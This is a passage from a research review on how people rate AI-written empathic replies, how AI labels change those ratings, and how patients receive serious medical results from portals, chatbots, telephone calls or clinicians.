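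*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which covers research beyond medicine, found an AI advantage of 0.54 across 19 effect sizes, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026). The 2026 paper's own experiment found advantages of 0.37 to 0.45 for three language models. The medical gap may be larger because doctors replying to messages are mainly trying to answer a question, while people in other experiments were often told to be empathic.

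Part of the AI's lead comes from how ordinary people write. In one of Wenger and colleagues' studies, ChatGPT's replies scored 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale than replies by undergraduate research assistants. In another, which used different situations and human replies selected for their quality, the lead was only 0.18 points. But Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that readers rated an AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders.

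*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* compares the AI's advantage to the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency for the average of many guesses to be better than a single guess. A language model learns from the writing of very many people, so its reply may resemble a blend of what many of them would say, and readers compare this with one person's reply. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* attributes the high ratings to a template that readers like. Someone who reads the same template every evening for a month might like it less than a rater who sees it once.

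### What happens when the reply carries an AI label

Most of those readers were judging replies to other people. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a complicated situation in their own lives, then gave each a reply from a human or an AI. They labelled the replies as human or AI independently of who had written them. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when the label named an AI. So the two effects work against each other when an AI's reply is honestly labelled.

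In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with 6,282 participants. They used replies written by an AI and told some people that a human had written them. People found the replies more empathic when told that a human had written them. The effect size in the first study was 0.34, according to *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, a student's plan to repeat that study.

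Rubin and colleagues also had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or care. According to a Harvard summary, the label made almost no difference to how people rated replies that expressed understanding, but they rated expressions of shared feeling or care as more empathic when they thought a human had written them. This is the best evidence for treating the three parts of comfort separately. People seem willing to believe that a machine has understood them, but they value sympathy less when they think nobody feels it.

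Even labeling a reply as human doesn't help much if people suspect that an AI was involved. Wenger and colleagues report that participants in a similar experiment by Rubin's team rated replies labeled as human as less empathic the more they thought an AI had edited them. A doctor's message of sympathy may therefore lose some of its value if the patient finds out that a chatbot polished it.

The label matters less in some experiments. Readers in the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues still preferred the AI's replies when they knew who had written them. Festor and colleagues used crossed labels and found only an unreliable penalty for advice about a breakup, a result they describe as at odds with earlier findings. Readers in both studies were judging replies to someone else's troubles, and may care less about sincerity than a person who needs comfort. But this can't fully explain the results,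 because Reis and colleagues found an empathy penalty among people who read medical advice given to strangers.

Labelling a reply as AI-written has a small effect in the studies that report the effect's size, and it is usually smaller than the advantage of the AI's wording. An openly labelled AI will therefore often comfort people about as well as a human stranger in a single exchange, or slightly better.

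### Closeness and self-disclosure

Kleinert and colleagues measured how close people felt to their partner in their friendship-building conversations, which is different from how empathic they found the partner's words. German students and a partner took turns answering questions by text for about 15 minutes. Some students got small-talk questions, and others got more personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was. The partner's answers were prepared in advance and came either from six real students or from six fictional students invented by PaLM 2, a Google language model.

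Participants then showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last. The table gives the averages for the more personal questions. The last column is calculated from the published averages and group sizes.

| Who wrote the answers | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

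The AI's answers made people feel closer than the human answers did when both were labelled as human (effect size about 0.36). This advantage seems to vanish with an AI label, hence the claim in the article's title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". But the statistical test of that claim was inconclusive. If the label had no effect on the AI's advantage, a change at least this large would still occur by chance about 15 times in 100. There is firmer evidence that the AI label reduced closeness on average, from 4.17 to 3.72. Even so, people who thought they were dealing with an AI felt about one point closer at the end than at the beginning.

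Kleinert and colleagues think the AI's answers worked well because they contained more self-disclosure. About 38% of the AI's words concerned the self, emotions or other people, compared with 32% in the human answers, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. But the AI's disclosures were about invented lives. A chatbot that is honest about being a machine has no childhood memories to share with a frightened patient, so it would lack the self-disclosure that seems to have made the difference.

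### Choosing who listens

In Wenger and colleagues' four studies, participants chose before each reply whether it would come from a human or from ChatGPT, and they got what they chose. They chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher. In the last study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to up to two of them. They rated the AI's replies only 0.26 points higher, both for empathy and for feeling heard.

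Rubin and colleagues also found that people would rather wait for a human's empathy than get a quick reply from an AI, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*. People may want something from a human that the rating scales don't measure well. Wenger and colleagues found that the AI did not consistently outperform good human replies on authenticity or on how connected people felt to the responder.

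An important weakness of their design is that people rated an AI's reply only when they had asked for one. They may have chosen the AI for problems that were easier to comfort them about, or when they were already in the mood for it. To find out how people react to a source they didn't want, researchers sometimes have to give them the one they didn't choose.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Yaoxi Shi and colleagues asked 1,951 people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and to say what they expected from talking about it with an AI or with a human stranger. On average, people expected the human to be more supportive (effect size 0.43) but more judgemental (0.71). They expected equally good advice from both, and slightly more confidentiality from the AI.

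Between 63% and 76% of participants in each study said they would rather talk to the AI. Those who did expected it to be much less judgemental than a human and almost as supportive. Those who preferred a human expected far more support (1.40) from a human than from the AI, and no more judgement. Fear of being judged therefore seems to attract people to machines only if they expect a human to judge them.

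This preference for the AI is the opposite of what Wenger and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a whole conversation, rather than a single reply, made people think more about being judged.

The study ended there for the first 250 participants. The researchers randomly assigned most of the others to a five-minute text chat with an AI or another participant, regardless of which they had chosen, and told them truthfully which one they were talking to. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. AI and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. The analysis covers the 944 people who shared an experience and whose chats went as planned.

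Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated their listener's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human did. They were also 1.22 points out of seven more satisfied, and keener to continue. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI did neither better nor worse than the human on empathy, enjoyment or wanting to continue. But those who got the AI were 0.52 points more satisfied, a small exception to the article's title.

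Another language model scored the AI's messages as no less empathic when people had wanted a human, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them. But the researchers randomly assigned the listener, not the preference. People who chose the AI may like AI more, so asking a reluctant patient to choose wouldn't necessarily make a chatbot's comfort help her.

The human listeners also set a low standard, since they were other paid participants and wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote 57. The researchers excluded about 23% of the people assigned to human chats but only 11% of those assigned to the AI, because of dropouts, technical trouble or too few messages. They report that including everyone who had a conversation didn't substantially change the results.

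After talking to a human, people found the listener 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, compared with 0.52 points for the AI. The fear of judgement that leads people to confide in machines may therefore be partly exaggerated, at least when the human is an anonymous stranger who has been told to be kind. But people who avoid human listeners never find this out. Those who had wanted a human got less support from the human than they had expected.

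### A month of daily conversations

After the five-minute chats, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. To see whether such a change in preference lasts, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

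Before and after the month, participants said whom they would want to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both an AI and a human.

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

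Preferences moved towards AI only when the conversations could become personal. Daily use alone didn't have this effect, since people who kept to non-personal topics hardly changed. The researchers adjusted for the groups' different starting levels. Compared with the non-personal group, preference for a human fell reliably more among people who discussed personal topics, but not among those who chose their own topics.

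People were also more likely to prefer AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. This link is weaker evidence, because someone who already likes confiding in a chatbot will give it more feelings to validate. The study also measured only stated preferences, not whether people talked less to their friends. Most still wanted to talk to a human, which in this question could mean a friend or a therapist, not only a stranger.

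### Comfort soon after bad news

Hardly any of this research took place in the minutes after a diagnosis. Shi's participants recalled an event from up to a month earlier, which could be a happy one. Wenger's participants imagined a situation or waited hours for a reply about a real one. APS Observer's *Teaching*, a guide to a review of 23 studies, reports that the most common design used outside raters and written descriptions of situations. The patients in Howcroft and colleagues' review had real medical worries, but other people judged the replies.

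Someone who has just learned that she has cancer may be too shocked to read a 57-word message, however kind it is. She may also need to know what to do next. Yin and colleagues think the AI in their study made people feel heard partly because it focused on emotional support rather than practical suggestions. That could suit a person describing a quarrel with her sister, but be less helpful to someone who doesn't know whether to go to hospital tonight.

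The listener in these experiments also had nothing to do with the bad news. If a machine has just told a patient she is seriously ill, its sympathy might seem less sincere, or she might be glad not to have to explain everything again to someone else. The human listeners were also mostly strangers who typed, whereas a patient might otherwise turn to a partner or a doctor she has known for years, who can sit with her and hold her hand.

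People can also feel heard without feeling better. Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that empathic care from health professionals reduces patients' pain and distress, but high ratings for a chatbot's wording don't prove that the chatbot has the same effect. An experiment on comfort after bad news would need to measure people's distress before and after the conversation, and again some days later.

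### Whether simulated sympathy is hollow

Some critics think a machine's comfort is worth little even if people like it. As Wenger and colleagues summarise their case, an AI doesn't share a person's pain or want to relieve it, so its sympathy is fake and perhaps deceptive. Human sympathy also takes effort, which shows the recipient that she matters to someone. Unlike a chatbot, a friend who stays on the phone until two in the morning gives up sleep to offer comfort.

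The studies partly support the point about effort. People felt more heard when they thought the responder had made more effort, and in two of the studies this link was clearly stronger for human replies. But on average they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have judged effort by how thorough the reply was, or answered as if the AI were a person.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges serious pitfalls but argues that an AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's lives, partly because it can avoid some biases that affect human empathy. On this view, what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted, and a frightened person's relief is real whether it comes from a person or a machine. The psychologist Desmond Ong describes another advantage of AI in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy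 in the Age of AI*: "It's always available, it's never tired, it's always patient."

*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* compares this relief to the placebo effect, in which patients feel better after a treatment with no active ingredient. It argues that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. Many people would object to a doctor who secretly prescribes sugar pills, even if the pills relieve pain.

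The comparison is most convincing when the comfort depends on a false belief. In Kleinert and colleagues' study, participants felt closer to the AI than to a human partner when they thought they were getting to know a fellow student, and a company that created closeness this way would be deceiving its customers. The comparison is less convincing for Shi and colleagues' experiments. People there could be wrong about what goes on inside the machine, but they knew they were talking to an AI, and many still felt supported.

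The two sides are also partly talking about different things. A patient can be calmer after talking to a chatbot, and the critics can still be right that it doesn't care about her. Having someone who cares affects more than how she feels that evening. A sister who is worried about her may phone the next day, drive her to the hospital and notice that she has stopped eating. The chatbot's kind words don't mean that anyone will do these things.

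The objection is therefore serious if a patient confides in a chatbot instead of her sister, and the shift in preferences over 28 days is a reason to watch for this. The objection is much weaker if she turns to the chatbot at two in the morning, when her sister is asleep and she would otherwise lie awake alone.

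## Results that arrive with no clinician present

Many patients learn serious results alone, from a website, a letter or a chatbot. Researchers who study them can't control the wording or the source as well as in an experiment, but the news is real and affects the patients' lives. These studies also include waiting, which most experiments leave out. If a patient's result is ready on Friday and her doctor can't see her until Tuesday, she can either get it from a website or chatbot or wait four days to learn it.

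### Bad news by telephone

Bad news given by telephone still comes from a person, so comparing it with news given face to face shows how much a doctor's physical presence matters. *The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person* (Mueller, Beck and colleagues, 2023) pooled nine studies of 1,284 patients. Only four compared how distressed patients were, while the other five mainly concerned satisfaction. The average for anxiety comes from three of those four, with 285 people. The fourth, an Australian study of melanoma patients, found no significant difference in anxiety or depression after 4, 8 or 17 months.

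People who got the news by telephone were very slightly more anxious than those who got it in person (0.10, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.35). The table shows the three studies behind that average. Positive numbers mean more anxiety after a telephone call.

| News | Follow-up | Told by telephone | Told in person | Difference in anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease | 6 weeks to a year | 39 | 44 | 0.31 (−0.12 to 0.75) |
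| Raised genetic risk of cancer | About a week | 47 | 41 | −0.15 (−0.56 to 0.27) |
| Cancer in the chest | 4 weeks | 54 | 60 | 0.14 (−0.23 to 0.51) |

A large harm from the telephone is therefore unlikely, but these studies could easily have missed a small one. For depression, the difference was also 0.10, with an even wider interval (−0.30 to 0.49). For symptoms of post-traumatic stress, two studies gave a difference of −0.01. The article prints an interval of −0.48 to 0.36, which seems to be a copying error, because one of the two studies has exactly those limits. Combining both studies gives roughly −0.31 to 0.29.

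None of the three studies shows how people felt during the call or that evening. The calls were also unusually well prepared, since trained staff made them and the patients knew a result was coming. In the Danish study of chest cancer, the clinic had already phoned patients twice to discuss its suspicions before giving them the diagnosis. An unexpected call from a stranger could be much worse.

The people who agreed to take part may also have cared less than most about how they received their results. In the study of genetic cancer risk, 208 people declined because they strongly preferred to hear in person. In Denmark, 31% of eligible patients declined random assignment, but most of them chose to hear by telephone. Preferences evidently differ, so an average difference close to zero doesn't show that either method suits everybody.

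Satisfaction varied much more between studies than distress did. In an American survey of 434 cancer patients, those who learned their diagnosis by telephone averaged 47 for satisfaction, compared with 68 for those told in person. Patients were also more satisfied when the conversation lasted over ten minutes and covered treatment, so short calls may explain part of the gap.

In a British study of women with breast cancer, 88% of those told their biopsy result by telephone were satisfied, compared with 66% of those told in person. But the women who were called also tended to hear sooner. Of these women, 84% had their result within a week of the biopsy, compared with 41% of the others, so they may have liked the speed rather than the telephone.

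In another trial, people learned which version of the *APOE* gene they have. One version raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. *Tele‐Genetic Versus Onsite Counseling for APOE Disclosure* reports no significant differences between online and in-person counselling among 93 people in Greece, but a trial of that size could miss a difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. A human explained the result to everyone in both groups, so the trial did not test the effect of removing the human.

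### Why patients often see results first

American hospitals used to hold back some results until a clinician had discussed them with the patient. These commonly included HIV tests, biopsies that might show cancer, and genetic tests for Huntington's disease, the diagnosis Mayer and colleagues used in their simulated consultations.

A federal rule that took effect on 5 April 2021 largely ended the practice of delaying test results so that a doctor could call first. The rule carries out a part of the 21st Century Cures Act that forbids "information blocking", or interfering with access to electronic health information. Patients who ask for their test results must be able to get nearly all of them electronically without delay. The government indicated that a hospital-wide policy of delaying results would probably count as information blocking, even if it was meant to give doctors time to call.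 Many hospitals therefore now post results on their patient portal, a website where patients can see their records, as soon as the laboratory has finished.

The portal only delivers the result. A patient who reads "invasive ductal carcinoma" on her phone is reading a diagnosis that a human made and worded for another professional, with no explanation attached.

*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) gives the first national estimate of how many patients see a test result on a portal before hearing about it from a clinician. Among 6,045 adults in a 2024 government survey who had had test results in the past year, 58% had seen a result this way. The share was 71% among college graduates and 31% among people who hadn't finished high school.

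Only 28% said anyone had given them a choice about seeing results first. Another 19% didn't know, so some clinics may offer a choice that patients don't notice or remember.

Two-thirds of patients who saw a result first said they had understood it "well" or "very well", while 89% said their clinicians usually or always explained things clearly. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first excludes patients who understood their result "fairly well", while the second includes those whose clinicians were clear only most of the time. Understanding also varied widely with confidence in using technology, from 77% among the most confident users to 53% among the least confident.

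### Worry after an abnormal result

In *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 8,139 patients and caregivers at four American medical centres who had looked at results on a portal in the first year after the rule took effect. The researchers asked them whether they wanted to keep receiving results immediately, even before a clinician had reviewed them, and whether looking at a result had changed how worried they were.

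| | All respondents | Results not normal |
|---|---|---|
| Want to keep receiving results immediately | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| More worried after looking | 7.5% | 16.5% |

The figures for worry cover only people who looked at their results before a clinician contacted them. Of these people, 46% said they were less worried afterwards, as expected, since most results were normal. Among those with an abnormal result, about one in six became more worried, and the rest reported less worry or no change.

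The figure of one in six probably understates what happens after very bad news. "Not normal" covers everything from slightly high cholesterol to cancer. The researchers also included people who answered "other" or "unknown", who made up about a third of the group. Three-quarters of the respondents had had blood tests, which rarely bring a diagnosis as frightening as a biopsy can.

The survey also had a low response rate (19%), and people upset enough by a result to stop using the portal would have been less likely to answer. Three of the four centres invited people who had already agreed to be contacted for research. Respondents had a median age of 64, and most had been to college. And 92% said a nurse or doctor had explained the reason for the test beforehand, so the result can't have come as a complete surprise to many of them.

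Another weakness of the survey is that everyone in it had immediate access to their results. Steitz and colleagues asked people to recall how their worry had changed, but had no comparison group that heard from a doctor first. Some of the people who became more worried would have been just as worried if a doctor had told them.

### Wanting to know and being upset

The answers in the two rows of that table come largely from the same people, although people don't usually ask for more of something that upsets them. Among those with results that weren't normal, 403 were more worried after looking, and only 116 didn't say they wanted immediate access. Even if all 116 were among the more worried, about 70% of the 403 would still have wanted to see their results immediately.

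A patient can reasonably want to see a result right away even if it upsets her. Suppose her biopsy result is ready on Friday and she will talk to her doctor on Tuesday. If she opens the portal, she may have a terrible weekend, worse than if she hadn't looked. But she would have worried anyway, and knowing lets her tell her husband, cancel a trip and write down questions for her doctor. She might feel differently if her doctor could call on Friday, but most surveys don't offer that choice.

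People may also prefer whatever they are used to. Mueller and colleagues describe a survey of 177 women with breast cancer in which 77% of those who had heard the news in person preferred that. Of those who had heard by telephone, half had no preference and 28% would rather have heard in person. Steitz and colleagues surveyed only people who already used a portal, so the near-unanimous support for immediate release may partly reflect habit.

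Preferences vary more when patients can set the delay themselves. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a review published in 2026, describes a Dutch portal where most users chose to see laboratory results after one day. Some later shortened the delay because they wanted more openness or time to prepare for an appointment. Others lengthened it because they found the results hard to understand. The review also found that some patients wanted to hear very serious results from a person before they appeared online, and that parents of children with cancer preferred to hear abnormal results from the child's doctor.

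These findings are consistent with the 96% in the American survey, because a person can generally want immediate access but make an exception for cancer. A single question about "test results" can't reveal that exception, since most people who answer it are probably thinking of blood tests.

Early access also affects clinics. After the rule took effect, patients looked at four times as many results before a clinician had discussed them, and sent twice as many messages within six hours of looking, according to a study that Steitz and colleagues cite. Before the rule, *Direct Release of Test Results to Patients Increases Patient Engagement* (Pillemer, Price and colleagues, 2016) found that patients used more care when one large health system released results directly. Patients may send a message because they are panicking or because they want to know whether to keep taking a tablet, so the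 number of messages is a poor measure of distress. It does show that patients often want a human soon after reading a result.

### A website or chatbot instead of a genetic counsellor

The eSMARTER trial tested what happens when a machine delivers and explains a serious result in place of a clinician. The participants were aged 60 to 80 and had taken an *APOE* test but didn't know the result. Researchers randomly assigned a third of them to learn it from a clinician by video call and two-thirds to learn it by themselves online. The online group could choose between a website and a chatbot, according to *Evaluation of Self‐Mediated Alternatives for Risk Testing Education and Return of Results*.

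It was a non-inferiority trial. In such a trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the results rule out anything worse. A successful trial shows that the new method is not much worse than the old one, but doesn't show that the two are equal.

Langbaum and colleagues compared giving people their genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease online with having a clinician give it, and published the results in *JAMA Neurology* in November 2026. *Генетический риск болезни Альцгеймера узнали онлайн — и тревожились не больше* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian report on the trial, gives the main findings for 651 participants. The online method was non-inferior for anxiety, distress about the result and knowledge of the disease after one week, six weeks and six months. People were more satisfied when a clinician gave the result, but only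 two participants in the online group asked to speak to a genetic counsellor.

This trial is the strongest evidence that a machine can give people a frightening result without upsetting them more than a human would. The results were real and mostly unwelcome, since 58% of participants had one copy of the risky variant and 10% had two. Both groups were at home, so a clinician's physical presence couldn't have affected their reactions. But the trial doesn't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the medium, because one group talked to someone they could see and the other mostly read text on a screen. It also can't show whether the chatbot did better or worse than the website, because participants chose between them.

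The average could also hide harm to the people with the worst news. *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress*, a study of 3,414 people who learned about their Alzheimer's risk, found more intrusive thoughts among those with riskier results. In eSMARTER, about 65 people had two copies of the variant, and about a third of participants had none, which was good news. If the website was more distressing only for people with two copies, the average would barely have changed.

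An *APOE* result is also much less urgent than a cancer diagnosis. People with the risky variant may never develop Alzheimer's disease, and they don't need to make a quick decision about surgery. Nearly all the participants were white and highly educated, they were already interested in memory research, and the researchers excluded people with depression. Nine in ten also completed a lesson about the gene before they saw their result, which patients who open a test result in a portal don't get.

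Mayer and colleagues found less stress with a supposed AI minutes after a simulated diagnosis, but eSMARTER first measured anxiety a week after people received a real result. Both findings can be right, because a machine might spare people some embarrassment at the time without changing how they feel a week later, when they are mostly thinking about the disease.

**Uptake.** Participants in eSMARTER could also have a blood test for p-tau217, a protein that reflects brain changes in Alzheimer's disease. *A randomized study of methods for returning APOE and pTau-217 results* (Erickson) reports that 158 of the 218 people who had learned their gene result from a clinician (72%) went on to learn their p-tau217 result, as did 347 of the 441 who had learned their gene result online (79%). The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that learning the first result online discouraged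 people from learning the second.

Erickson reports that 76 of the 681 people who enrolled left the trial early. At least 22 must have left before learning their gene result, because only 659 people learned it. If the others left because the result upset them, the later questionnaires would have missed some of the most distressed participants.

A larger trial, BRIDGE, tested whether a chatbot could take over an earlier part of the counsellor's work. *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* describes the trial, which randomly assigned patients at two American health systems who met the guidelines for genetic cancer testing to either a chatbot that explained genetic testing or an improved version of the usual service. The 1,554 people in the chatbot group received an invitation through their patient portal, and those who didn't respond got a reminder and up to two telephone calls.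 The main aim was to find out whether as many people would complete the education and the test with the chatbot as with the improved service.

*Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models*, the report on the trial, presents the findings as support for wider use of chatbots. It also cites a review of six studies in which an average of 37% of people (interval 15% to 66%) completed a chatbot's assessment of their genetic cancer risk. Chatbots can reach people whom counsellors don't have time to call, but many of those people won't finish the conversation.

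BRIDGE doesn't show how people react to bad news from a chatbot, because its chatbot didn't deliver any. Most research on chatbots in cancer genetics has the same limitation. *Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment* reviewed 14 studies, and the chatbot also educated people after the test in only one of them. The AYA-RISE trial (2026), with 106 young people, gave participants a chatbot in addition to a clinic visit. This design can show whether adding a chatbot is useful, but not whether a chatbot can replace the clinician.

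### Patients who ask a chatbot before the doctor calls

Patients can now paste a whole report into ChatGPT and ask what it means, without waiting for a hospital to offer them a chatbot. In a survey that Steitz and colleagues ran in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, about 40% of respondents had searched the internet after seeing a result.

It is hard to say how many patients ask chatbots about their test results. Alemdar and colleagues cite an online study in which 21% of respondents had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and the figure is about a third in more recent American polls. Both figures cover all health questions, not only test results. Alemdar and colleagues recruited their own interviewees at a clinic in Türkiye, where 20 of the 27 patients they considered had used a chatbot since their cancer diagnosis, but this is a small sample from one hospital.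 Most of the 20 used ChatGPT, a general chatbot rather than a medical one.

Jeffries (2026) describes in *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* how two large American hospital systems, the Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai, are adapting to patients who bring diagnoses and questions from a chatbot to their appointments.

The patients in Türkiye who asked a chatbot about a result before their doctor could explain it had mixed experiences. K12, a 34-year-old woman with breast cancer, took screenshots of her reports as they appeared in the hospital's system and asked ChatGPT to interpret them. She said this gave her preliminary relief, but "hearing it from my physician's mouth is a completely different feeling." For K10, a 42-year-old woman also with breast cancer, the chatbot made the wait worse. "I couldn't go to bed until the morning," she said. Her doctor later reassured her, and she stopped asking ChatGPT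 or Google about illness.

Alemdar and colleagues conclude that the relief patients got from a chatbot was temporary and that lasting reassurance came mainly from the doctor. But the doctor also spoke last, had examined the patients and could offer treatment, any of which might have reassured them. The interviewer was an oncologist at the clinic who was treating some of the participants, so they may have been reluctant to say they preferred a chatbot to their doctor. The researchers acknowledge this risk and had people who weren't involved in the patients' care analyse the interviews.

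The relief is justified only if the chatbot is right. Alemdar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 56 cancer studies in which chatbots' answers were accurate 76% of the time on average, and 67% on questions of diagnosis. Current models probably do better than the ones tested. But a wrong answer could still frighten a healthy patient or reassure one who needs urgent hospital care, and a patient who can't read the report herself has no way to notice the error.

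Some patients also hid their chatbot use from their doctors. K02, a 55-year-old man with gastric cancer, showed his doctor what he had learned from a chatbot, and the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him. Others expected a similar reaction, so they presented the chatbot's information without saying where it came from. A doctor may therefore gently prepare a patient for a diagnosis the patient already knows. The doctor also loses the chance to correct anything the chatbot got wrong.

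### A machine compared with a doctor or with waiting

K10 and K12 both later compared a chatbot with their doctor, but their doctor hadn't been available when they asked the chatbot. Much of the disagreement about results without a clinician comes from confusing two comparisons, a chatbot with a doctor and a chatbot with no doctor available. The table shows which comparison each study makes.

| Study | How people got the news | Compared with |
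|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | A human by telephone | A human in person |
| *Tele‐Genetic Versus Onsite Counseling for APOE Disclosure* | A human online | A human in person |
| eSMARTER | A website or chatbot | A human by video |
| Steitz and colleagues | A portal, before a clinician made contact | Their own worry before looking |
| Alemdar and colleagues | A chatbot's reading of a report, often before the doctor's | Waiting, and the doctor's explanation afterwards |

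Only eSMARTER compares a machine with a human who was available to give the same result. Its findings suggest that some people don't need a human to tell them, at least for a genetic risk and with careful preparation. The last two studies in the table concern people who would otherwise have waited for their results, but neither had a comparison group that waited. They can show that many patients want to know at once and that some of them have a dreadful night, but not whether those patients would have slept better without knowing.

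A hospital could test how the delivery of a biopsy result affects distress by randomly assigning consenting patients to one of four groups while they wait for the result. The first group would see the bare report on the portal as soon as it was ready, and the second would see it then with a chatbot's explanation. A doctor would phone patients in the third group as soon as the report was ready, and would explain it to those in the fourth at an appointment some days later. Patients would rate their distress every day from the biopsy onwards, so that the days of waiting counted too. Comparing the first two groups would show what the chatbot adds for a patient on her own, and comparing the second and third would show what she loses by not hearing from a doctor. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much harm the waiting does.

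## Whether and how an AI system should deliver a diagnosis or assessment

Hospitals and developers have to decide what an AI system should do with a serious result before anyone runs such a trial. A common answer is that it should let a human tell the patient. The argument for this rests on four claims: patients want to hear the news from a human, a machine would distress them more, someone who can care should acknowledge bad news, and someone must be accountable for what the patient hears. These claims are about who delivers the result, so a person could accept all four and still be happy for software to read the scan.

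### What patients say they want

Patients' dislike of receiving medical news from a machine is clearest in a small American focus group. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 17 adults to rate from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be with five uses of AI.

| What the AI does | Average comfort | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Takes notes while doctor and patient talk | 4.24 | 2 to 5 |
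| Spots a herniated disc on a scan, which the radiologist confirms | 4.00 | 2 to 5 |
| Suggests to a clinician that a patient should have an HIV test | 3.94 | 1 to 5 |
| Gives opinions on the patient's records, as a chatbot on the portal | 3.68 | 2 to 5 |
| Tells the patient by video that she has diabetes, in the form of a virtual human | 1.68 | 1 to 4 |

A physician had made the diabetes diagnosis, so the low score in the last row is not about how accurately a machine can diagnose. Foresman and colleagues conclude that comfort fell as human interaction fell. But the portal chatbot also deals with the patient without a clinician present, and it scored only 0.26 points below the HIV suggestion and two points above the virtual human. Something else about the virtual human must have put people off. It gave a new diagnosis, took the doctor's place at an appointment, and imitated a person. The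 scenarios differed in all three ways at once, so any of them could be the reason.

The participants' comments suggest that the seriousness of the news mattered. One would not want to hear about a brain tumour from an AI, and another wanted the doctor's empathy when the news meant a major change in lifestyle. But some liked the idea of going back to the virtual human afterwards with questions they had forgotten to ask, so patients might welcome it soon after a diagnosis even if they would not want it to deliver one. The study was a single two-hour session, and 11 of the 17 participants had a master's degree or higher, so the scores are only a rough guide to what other patients would say.

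Studies of cancer patients are larger, but they mostly cover AI as an assessor. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of 2,114 patients. In the nine studies that compared preferences for a physician, an AI or both together, most patients wanted a physician who uses AI. In one study of skin cancer screening, 166 of 199 people chose this combination. Some patients would have trusted an AI alone, especially if it was more accurate. Many worried that AI would mean shorter appointments and fewer chances to question the physician who now gives them their results. Only 99 of the 2,114 patients had cancer that had spread, so the review shows little about the people who get the worst news.

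For *Preparing for an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Future* (2023), Jeyakumar, Younus and colleagues interviewed 12 Canadian patients before ChatGPT existed. One patient wanted a person who could "not only answer our questions, but understand our fears and worries", and also wanted a health professional as a coach to help with anything the AI left unclear.

All these people were predicting how they would feel, and Zhou and colleagues' comparison of imagined and real encounters suggests that such predictions can be wrong. Hospitals should still take patients' wishes into account, because people should have a say in how they learn that they are ill. The wish for a human messenger is a good reason to let every patient ask for one, but patients who would rather read the result alone shouldn't have to wait for a doctor.

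### A doctor on a robot's screen

In March 2019, an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, to the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. According to Inquirer Technology's *California man learns he's dying from doctor on robot video* (2019), a nurse looked in to say that a doctor would be making his rounds. A robot then rolled in, and a doctor on its video screen told Quintana that he had no lung left to work with and would probably die within days. His granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, was alone with him and had expected a routine visit. His daughter, Catherine Quintana, said that such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine".

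However, humans made the assessment and gave the news, and the machine was only the channel. The case therefore can't show how families react to an AI messenger, but the family's complaints can help identify what people object to when they object to "a machine".

Several complaints were about preparation. CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die* reports that the daughter had received no notice that the hospital used video visits in this way. MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019) reports that Wilharm did not recognise the doctor and that the nurse in the room stayed silent. Other complaints were about how the doctor behaved. The daughter found him matter-of-fact, with no bedside manner. When Wilharm asked whether her grandfather might next go home for hospice care, the doctor replied that he didn't know whether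 Quintana would get home.

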